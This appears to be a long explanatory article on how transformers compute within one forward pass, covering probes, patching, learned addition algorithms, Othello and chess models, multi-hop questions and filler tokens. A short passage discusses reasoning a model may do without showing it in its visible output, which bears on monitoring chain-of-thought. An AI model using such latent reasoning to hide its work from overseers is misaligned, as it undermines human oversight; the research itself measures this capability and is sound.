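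Why pretrained models make so little use of composition remains unclear. To test whether the cause is the training objective or the architecture, Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics. These networks used deeper layers for later steps, whereas a Llama model fine-tuned on such problems mostly did not. The small transformers used still more of their layers when training counted only errors in the answer and ignored errors in predicting the question, which is largely unpredictable. Their accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems then rose from 41 to 48 percent. These results suggest that the cause is the training rather than the architecture, but the researchers examined the use of layers on only four examples, in models with 244 million parameters.

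A larger version of this experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train language models from scratch on the same text, with the same number of parameters but with 12, 24, 48 or 96 layers. They would mix a known share of serial problems into the text, such as family stories or shuffled cups, with the answer required immediately, and record the longest problem each model solved reliably. In other runs, they would raise the share of serial problems or leave unpredictable tokens out of the training objective. A control task that needs little depth, such as telling whether the number of swaps is odd or even, would show whether the deeper models were simply better at everything.

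If the deeper models solved longer problems even when such problems were rare in the text, the number of layers would constrain language models as companies train them now. If all the models failed at the same length until such problems became more common, and only then did the deeper ones solve longer problems, training would be the first obstacle and depth the next. If the deeper models never solved longer problems than the shallower ones, although deeper networks trained on a single task do, learning general language would be preventing the extra layers from composing results, and adding more layers would mainly reduce the error of an average.

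## What researchers have found inside the forward pass

Removing layers from a network shows only which of them matter. To find out what the layers compute, researchers read the vectors in the residual stream, then change them and check whether the output changes as expected. They have done this for arithmetic, board games and short factual questions. Some networks run procedures that work on any input of the right kind, others rely on many narrow rules, and a single model can do both.

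### Reading a vector and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors. To learn whether a chess model records where the white queen is, they would collect vectors $h$ from thousands of games, label each with the queen's true square, and fit

$$p(\text{square} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, not the chess model's weights. If the probe predicts the right square in games it was not trained on, the vectors contain that information.

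The model may not use the information that a probe recovers. The vector at the word "Lisbon" might let a probe recover the number of letters in the word, though the model doesn't need that number to name the country Lisbon is in. A powerful probe can also do the computation itself. In chess, for example, it can work out the queen's square from traces of the moves, which even a network with random weights passes on.

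Researchers therefore intervene on the model's activity. In activation patching, the method Curth and colleagues used on family stories, they replace a vector in one run with a vector from another. Suppose they run a model on "22 + 59" but replace the vector at "22" with the vector at "36" from a run on "36 + 59". If the answer changes from 81 to 95, later layers were using that vector to find the first number. In ablation, a cruder method, researchers set part of the network's activity to zero or to its average and see what the model can no longer do.

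Interventions can mislead too. Researchers may build a vector unlike any that occurs naturally, and later layers may respond to it in odd ways. When an ablation has no effect, another part of the network may have supplied the same information. A successful patch shows where the information is, but not how the next layers use it.

### Addition on a clock face

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out nearly all of the algorithm that a small one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They had trained it on about 30 percent of all pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the rest, but after much longer training it was nearly perfect on all pairs.

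The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. The method is easier to follow modulo 12, where each unit is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, it represents 8 by the cosine and sine of 240 degrees, (−0.5, −0.87), and 7 by those of 210 degrees, (−0.87, −0.5). Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
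$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The first is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, which represents 3, and 15 modulo 12 is 3.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position on the dial and this point. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second dial, on which each unit is 150 degrees, widens the gap. On that dial 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives 3 a total of 2, and no other number gets more than 1. Nanda's network used five dials, each with a different number of degrees per unit.

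A memorized table for this task would need 12,769 entries and could not give answers for pairs missing from training. The network's method gives those answers, so next-token training can produce a general procedure. However, the setting was very favourable because the network was trained for a long time on only this task. Other small transformers trained on modular addition learned a different method, which researchers named "Pizza", as opposed to the "Clock" method used here.

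### Two accounts of addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in three ordinary language models, which had to add two numbers below 100 and answer immediately. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent.

Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector at a number $a$ as a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair gives the number's position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. The circle with $T$ = 2 separates odd from even numbers. On the circle with $T$ = 10, the numbers 37 and 47 share a position because they end in the same digit. The circle with $T$ = 100 and $a$ itself indicate the number's approximate size. They call this a helical representation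 because a point that goes around a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in the nine-part helix approximation in place of the real 4,096-entry vector. At the best layer, the real vector raised the correct answer's score (before the softmax) by 8.34, the helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses for addition.

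They then traced how GPT-J computes the sum across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

The central step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they could not find this calculation in the network. When they replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values. The helix also did worse than a standard statistical summary of the vectors at dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

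Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They looked at neurons, the single units in the MLPs. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these small contributions make 158 the most likely answer.

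They first isolated the circuit, the set of components that does arithmetic. For a circuit $c$ they measured

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component's activity replaced by its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. This does not mean that the researchers understand 96 percent of the calculation, only that the components they kept can reproduce most of the result.

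An automatic procedure sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of rule, though the criterion was loose, and a neuron could qualify if a little over 60 percent of the relevant prompts overlapped. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums its rule covers by 29 points on average, from 95 percent. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the sums it got wrong, however, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

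The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that reads the dial with $T$ = 10 can become active for every sum that ends in 5, and a plot of its activity would look like a rule about last digits. Many such neurons could together carry out a single general method. Removing them would break the model's arithmetic whether they were parts of one method or separate tricks, so the ablations do not show which account is right.

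The helix shows that the rules use a shared, orderly representation of numbers, so the model has more than a list of memorized sums. But a model that gets a fifth of its two-number sums wrong is not running an exact addition algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses, and the helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

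### A board the network never saw

Othello is a better test than arithmetic of whether a network represents a situation that its text describes. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the training data did not include the rules or the layout of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times. When the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network did almost as well on games that began with that move, so it was not recalling games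 it had seen.

Probes could read the contents of the squares from the network's vectors with an error of 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent for a network with random weights. The researchers then changed the vectors during a pass so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They averaged about 0.1 errors, compared with 2.7 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

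These results are hard to explain as surface processing. The network was trained only on sequences of squares, yet it used an internal record of the board, and that record still worked in situations that no training sequence could have covered. Nanda and two co-authors later found that a linear probe can read this record if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The network evidently represents the board relative to the player who moves next.

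Nikankin and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board with many separate heuristics. So even an orderly representation that the whole network relies on can come from a collection of separate rules.

### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT learned from random games, which include every sort of position. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. By the usual standards, the models had learned the map, since their next turn was legal almost every time and a probe could recover the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases.

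Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter test, taken from the theory of finite-state automata. A model with a coherent map should allow exactly the same directions after any two routes that lead to the same intersection, provided the destination is also the same. If the routes end at different intersections, it should allow some sequence of directions after one but not the other. The models often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one model's directions, it included streets that do not exist and could not fit into the real city.

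Because of these errors, a model trained on the shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its trips when the researchers forced a detour at 1 percent of turns, down from nearly all without detours. A model trained on random walks through the city did much better. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed the coherence tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Strong players and drivers who take the shortest routes visit only some of the possible states, so training on their games and trips rarely penalizes a network's mistakes about the others.

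Vafa and several co-authors extended this work in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which introduces an inductive bias probe. Instead of reading a model's vectors, they train the model briefly on small artificial datasets and see how it extends each one to new inputs. A physicist who saw the gravitational force on a few planets would extend the pattern with Newton's law,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

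where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The transformer in this experiment had learned to predict planets' positions very accurately. When the researchers trained it to predict forces as well, its answers followed no sensible law, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one set of solar systems to another.

The network may still have had a model of orbits. Kepler could predict a planet's position without knowing about gravity, because the shape and timing of the orbit are enough. The network had apparently learned something similarly narrow. The Othello models also tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were different. Next-token training rewarded the distinctions needed to predict the next token, and these networks mostly learned only those.

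Together, these experiments support part of the sceptics' case. A transformer can make nearly perfect predictions, and a probe of it can even succeed, even if its internal model fails when conditions change.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Othello-GPT and the taxi models are small, and each learned only one thing. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Its neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for its MLPs that consists of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, drew the results as a diagram of the forward pass, and checked the diagram by intervening in the original model.

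In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and combined with features related to capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore identified the state and used it to find the capital within a single pass. The diagram also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped Texas, so both a two-step inference and a simple association contributed to the answer.

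For the sum 36 + 59, the diagram showed parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result, and another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. The feature for this last-digit rule was also active in texts with no written sum, such as where the year of a journal article followed from its volume number, so even a rule this narrow can be reused. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

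In a third experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although training had scored it only on predicting the next token, the model chose words to lead up to a rhyme several tokens ahead.

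The method leaves much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model built from substitute features predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The diagrams also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. The published examples show that these mechanisms exist in the model, but not that they are typical of it.

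### Seeing the next moves in chess

Chess programs usually search through possible continuations, but the main network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, can propose a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network computes future moves during that pass.

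A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line. That alone would be weak evidence that the network was looking ahead, since the best continuation is often easy to guess from a strong position. But patching also showed that the vectors at squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves.

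Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network can process information about moves up to seven ahead, and about more than one line of play. How it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

Jenner and colleagues selected tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without looking ahead, so their results do not show how many of the network's ordinary moves depend on look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. In these puzzles, look-ahead finds the right move, but learned preferences about moves override it.

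Leela is also a special case because its training data came from an explicit search, so learning to predict the search's results directly improved its score. Training on ordinary text rewards looking ahead much less, which makes the language model's planned rhymes more surprising.

### Unspoken words in the middle layers

The most extensive recent study of this kind is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wanted to find the concepts a model could put into words at each point in a pass, whether or not it was about to do so.

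For every layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 varied prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$ (a Jacobian, in mathematical terms), and used it to turn the vector into a list of words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

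$W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and "norm" rescales the vector. The logit lens is the same formula without $J_\ell$, and it often produces gibberish in earlier layers because vectors there have a different format. The averaging picks out directions that tend to make the model output a word across many contexts, now or later.

Each word in the vocabulary now has a direction $v$ in every layer. To swap two concepts, the researchers put their directions in a matrix $V$, calculate the amount $c$ of each in the vector, and exchange the amounts:

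$$c = V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If a vector contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new vector contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the vector stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

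The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contains some of the direction for "8". If so, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model had used the animal before it had the number.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions matter more to the answer than others that carry the same information. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply the concept. They then split this representation into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the rest changed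 the answer in 28 percent of cases, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

The lens also showed longer chains. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one pass, 21 first ranked top in the lens about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 in the last layers. Patching confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where it appeared. Csordás and colleagues had found that the second half of a Llama model mostly adjusts the prediction of the next token. In Opus 4.5, however, all three steps of this calculation appeared in the second half, so late layers can build on earlier results for at least some problems.

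### When the same information goes unused

Gurnee and colleagues also found that information can be present in a model without being used for a task. They showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the text, or say whether the language changed partway through. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A probe for the language would have succeeded in all four tasks, so it would not have revealed this difference between them.

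The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. The heaviest suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions nearly to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on school arithmetic fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once.

Both sides can cite these results. A model that gives the number of legs on an ant after the unstated concept "spider" is replaced with "ant" is doing more than continuing a familiar string of words. But much of what a model does, including most ordinary text prediction, doesn't need explicit intermediate concepts like these, so fluent writing is poor evidence that it is reasoning about the subject.

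### What the comparison with a global workspace claims

According to global workspace theory, from neuroscience, most of the brain's work happens in separate, unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts they find with their lens have a similar function. The model can report these concepts, call them up when instructed, reason with them, and use them in many tasks. Only a few can be present at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six were present at a time.

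The researchers' claim is about function, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences. They also don't claim to have found the brain's architecture in the model, because a forward pass has no feedback loops and they did not show that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised modules.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who both helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the comparison. They regard the lack of feedback as a key difference, though they think successive layers and the loop through written tokens may partly make up for it. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say the case for a workspace is not conclusive, but they think the results count strongly against the idea that models only repeat learned associations.

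The lens misses most of what happens in a pass. The directions it reads never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity. It produces mostly noise in the first third of the network and can name only concepts that have a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what makes a concept enter the supposed workspace. Most of the work comes from a company studying its own models, although Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

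### Telling one procedure from many rules

To determine whether a model uses one procedure or many rules, researchers have to vary many inputs systematically. They can't distinguish the two by checking that the model's answers are correct or by examining single neurons.

To test whether a model adds with one procedure or many rules, researchers could look for a single operation on the vectors that raises any number by one, such as rotating each circle in the helix by a small amount. They would apply it to the first number in all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If the model uses one procedure, the answer should rise by one every time, including when the tens digit changes, as from 39 to 40. If it uses many rules, the operation should fail in some regions, mostly at the edges of the rules, such as the limits of 150 and 180 in the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

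Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model and asked for the capital, the language and the continent. If the model uses a general representation of the country to answer all three questions, the swap should change all three answers, and in this example it did. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, however, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures may mean that the model handles small numbers with separate rules, or that its working representation of a number doesn't match the direction for the number's name.

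Researchers could run a stronger test by training a model from scratch without any sum that adds a number in the forties to a number ending in 7, then testing it on those sums. Success would rule out a table of memorized pairs, but the model could still be using separate rules for size and last digit that combine freely, which would already be a general procedure over the range they cover. Researchers could then train more models on larger and larger numbers and count the neurons each needs for addition. The count should level off if the models handle digits one at a time, and keep growing if they rely on a collection of ranges and special cases.

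## How much a model can do without writing out steps

Tracing a circuit shows how a model solves one kind of problem, but not how hard a problem it can solve in a single pass. To measure this limit, researchers make the model answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and call its accuracy no-CoT performance.

### Making a model answer at once

Developers train most current models to write out their work, so asking a model to skip it is often not enough. Researchers usually add a few examples in which the answer directly follows the question. Many also write the start of the reply, such as "Answer:", so that the model has to continue with an answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, used these methods on 13 models and turned off reasoning in the settings.

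Some companies do not let users write part of a model's reply, so outsiders have to rely on the model's cooperation and the company's settings to keep it from writing out steps. This is the case for GPT-5.5, which got 99.8 percent of arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations right, compared with 23.2 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 may have become much better at calculating within a forward pass, or it may have done some reasoning the interface did not show. Baherwani and colleagues could not control how each provider ran its models, and they do not use the scores to rank the models.

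Even an immediate answer can take more than one pass. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which tokenizers usually split into several tokens, so the model gets extra passes for the later digits. A model may also recall an answer instead of working it out, since past competition questions are on the web, often with solutions. Randomly generated sums avoid this problem, but they test a narrower skill.

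The result also depends heavily on the task. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, got 99.3 percent of four-digit multiplications right but 18.9 percent of nested sums. Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8 percent of the multiplications and 45.8 percent of the nested sums. Each operation in a nested sum needs the result of the one before, while much of a multiplication can be done in parallel, so neither score alone measures what a model can do in one pass.

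### Minutes of human work in one pass

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expressed no-CoT performance in human time. He had models answer mostly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, then compared their success with the time a person would need. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses the same method for much longer tasks. It fits a curve of the form

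$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model solves a problem which takes a person $t$ minutes, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, Greenblatt found a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. If $\beta$ were 1, the model would solve a third of the problems that take a person seven minutes. Among Anthropic's strongest models, the horizon had doubled about every nine months.

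Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem, and did not time any people. If all the estimates were twice too long, the true horizon would be half as long but would have grown at the same rate. Errors that vary with difficulty would matter more, because they would change the growth rate too. Opus 4.5 might also give a problem a low estimate because the problem is easy for models, which would make the curve fit better than it should.

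The figure applies only to problems like these. A person can spend three minutes on a sum that a model computes in a few layers, or take ten seconds to answer a question that requires several lookups, each depending on the one before.

### Questions that join two facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires combining two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Models often fail to answer such two-hop questions immediately, but they can answer them by first writing down the middle step, which here is John Lennon.

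A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops, since "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many texts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts in 80 percent of cases when the middle fact was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps inside Claude similarly worked best for countries and worst for number words.

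Balesni and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to prevent shortcuts. They then asked two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The models could answer with a chain of thought. Without one, they succeeded when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, and otherwise failed completely.

Newer models are better at combining real facts without writing out steps. In 2026 Greenblatt tested models on questions that chain facts together, such as the two-hop question of which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 46 percent of two-hop questions and 18 percent of three-hop questions right, while GPT-4 got less than 10 percent of two-hop questions right. No model he tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

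In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six hops from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts and tested each model only on chains for which it could state every fact when asked directly. Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron) correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions, but at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops.

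OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may go further. In informal trials in September 2026, it immediately answered some newly invented four- and five-hop questions that its predecessor nearly always got wrong. But Astra repeats layers within a pass, so its results are weaker evidence of what a fixed stack of layers can do.

### Why the second fact may come too late

One hypothesis is that models find the first fact in a later layer than the one that stores the second. Suppose a network doesn't identify the performer as John Lennon until layer 25, but the MLP that stores his wife's name is in layer 20. Layer 25 can't send "Lennon" back to layer 20, so the network can't combine the two facts even though both are in its weights. Writing the name solves the problem because the written token enters at layer 1 and passes through layer 20.

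*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes early evidence from two 2024 studies. Yang and colleagues found that models identify the middle fact internally, but found weaker evidence for the second hop. Biran and colleagues located the middle fact in early layers and the second hop in later ones. They corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers by copying a vector from a late layer into an earlier one and letting the pass continue from there.

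This result fits the hypothesis, but the copied vector also goes through some layers twice, so the experiment can't distinguish a fact in too early a layer from a calculation that needed more layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes more generally, from Biran and colleagues' work and a later study, that higher layers often do not use the middle fact even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

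Models may not work through the hops in order. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), recall happens across positions as well as layers, so the accumulated words of a question can make a later fact available without the model going strictly hop by hop. The study doesn't establish how far this recall causes the final answer, though it seems to matter more in weaker models and on questions with more hops.

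A network could get around the problem by storing the same facts at several depths, but it would have to learn them several times. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially. Training on examples in a planned order reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem.

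Sanford and colleagues' networks needed far fewer layers than hops because they looked up every hop in the prompt at the same time. A network can't easily do this with facts stored in its weights, since it can retrieve a fact only once it has the name to look up.

### Facts in the prompt

If a model retrieves facts from its weights too late to combine them, it should combine facts in the prompt more easily. A network that works out a name in layer 25 can still look for it in the prompt at layer 26. Detkov and colleagues found that models did much better with facts in the prompt. They stated the facts of a chain there, replaced all names with invented ones, and added 16 false trails that used the same kinds of relation. Every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly and at least 94 percent of those with three hops. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81 percent with four hops, 58 percent with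 five and 29 percent with six.

The models did much worse on a different two-hop task. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. All the models could name a direct neighbour, but they found a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Since each point had about three connections on average, a random choice would be right about one time in seven, so the weakest models were probably guessing.

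Both tasks have two hops, and the models have dozens of layers. In the Wikidata chains, each name leads to one next name. In the random network, each point leads to several others, and the model must exclude the starting point and its direct neighbours. So the number of hops alone does not determine how hard a question is to answer in a single pass.

Models also need a lot of training to learn to combine even two facts in a prompt. A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, tested models with 8 billion parameters that had trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years, and asked when one of those others was born. The transformers answered correctly about 50 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt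 included 500 tokens of background text. Models of this size have far more layers than two lookups require, so the obstacle is what they learned in training rather than the number of layers.

### What a row of dots can add

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, that researchers sometimes insert between the question and the answer. The network computes a full column of vectors for each dot, and later positions can use the results through attention. But the dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the first. Filler tokens therefore add parallel computation but almost no serial depth.

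Some problems need this kind of extra room. To decide whether any three numbers in a list of 12 add up to zero, one can check each of the 220 possible triples independently. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to solve a problem of this kind with dots, but only if their training includes written-out examples of a suitable parallel method.

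*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) works out what such padding can add in theory. An ordinary transformer compares at most about $N^2$ pairs of positions in a text of $N$ tokens, so it may not have room for $N^3$ separate checks, but padding provides that room. With a fixed number of layers, polynomially many filler tokens in $N$, and numerical precision that grows as $\log N$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 (in a version where a simple program can construct the network for each length). With constant precision, they can solve exactly those in AC0.

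Padding thus lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0, but no others. Svete and colleagues found that widening the vectors or changing the type of attention doesn't raise this limit, once each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. So unless TC0 and NC1 are equal, dots can't replace a written record of the cups on lists of every length.

### Filler tokens in large models

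In 2023, researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. But in Greenblatt's 2025 tests of newer models, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent, and repeating the problem helped about as much. He also found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 percent when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

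Baherwani and colleagues used the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives some of their results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Nested sums, no filler | Nested sums, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
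| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained from filler only on multiplication, as one might expect if filler adds parallel work. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also gained on the nested sums. The largest reported gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent for Opus 4.6 on nested sums, is unreliable because users can't write part of that model's reply, and the published margin of error implies that only about 80 of 1,000 answers counted.

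Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to study the vectors at filler positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten and carbon. They could read one number at the early filler dots and the other at later dots, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

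They also tested whether the answer depends on these vectors. They took two questions that required adding the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second. The model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases, so the dots influence the result but don't determine it.

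Filler also helped with a chain of equations in which each value depends on the one before, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. This seems surprising if dots add almost no serial depth. With filler, the intermediate values appeared at the same sequence of depths as without it, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The network's layers could probably already compute the whole chain, and the extra positions made its steps more reliable.

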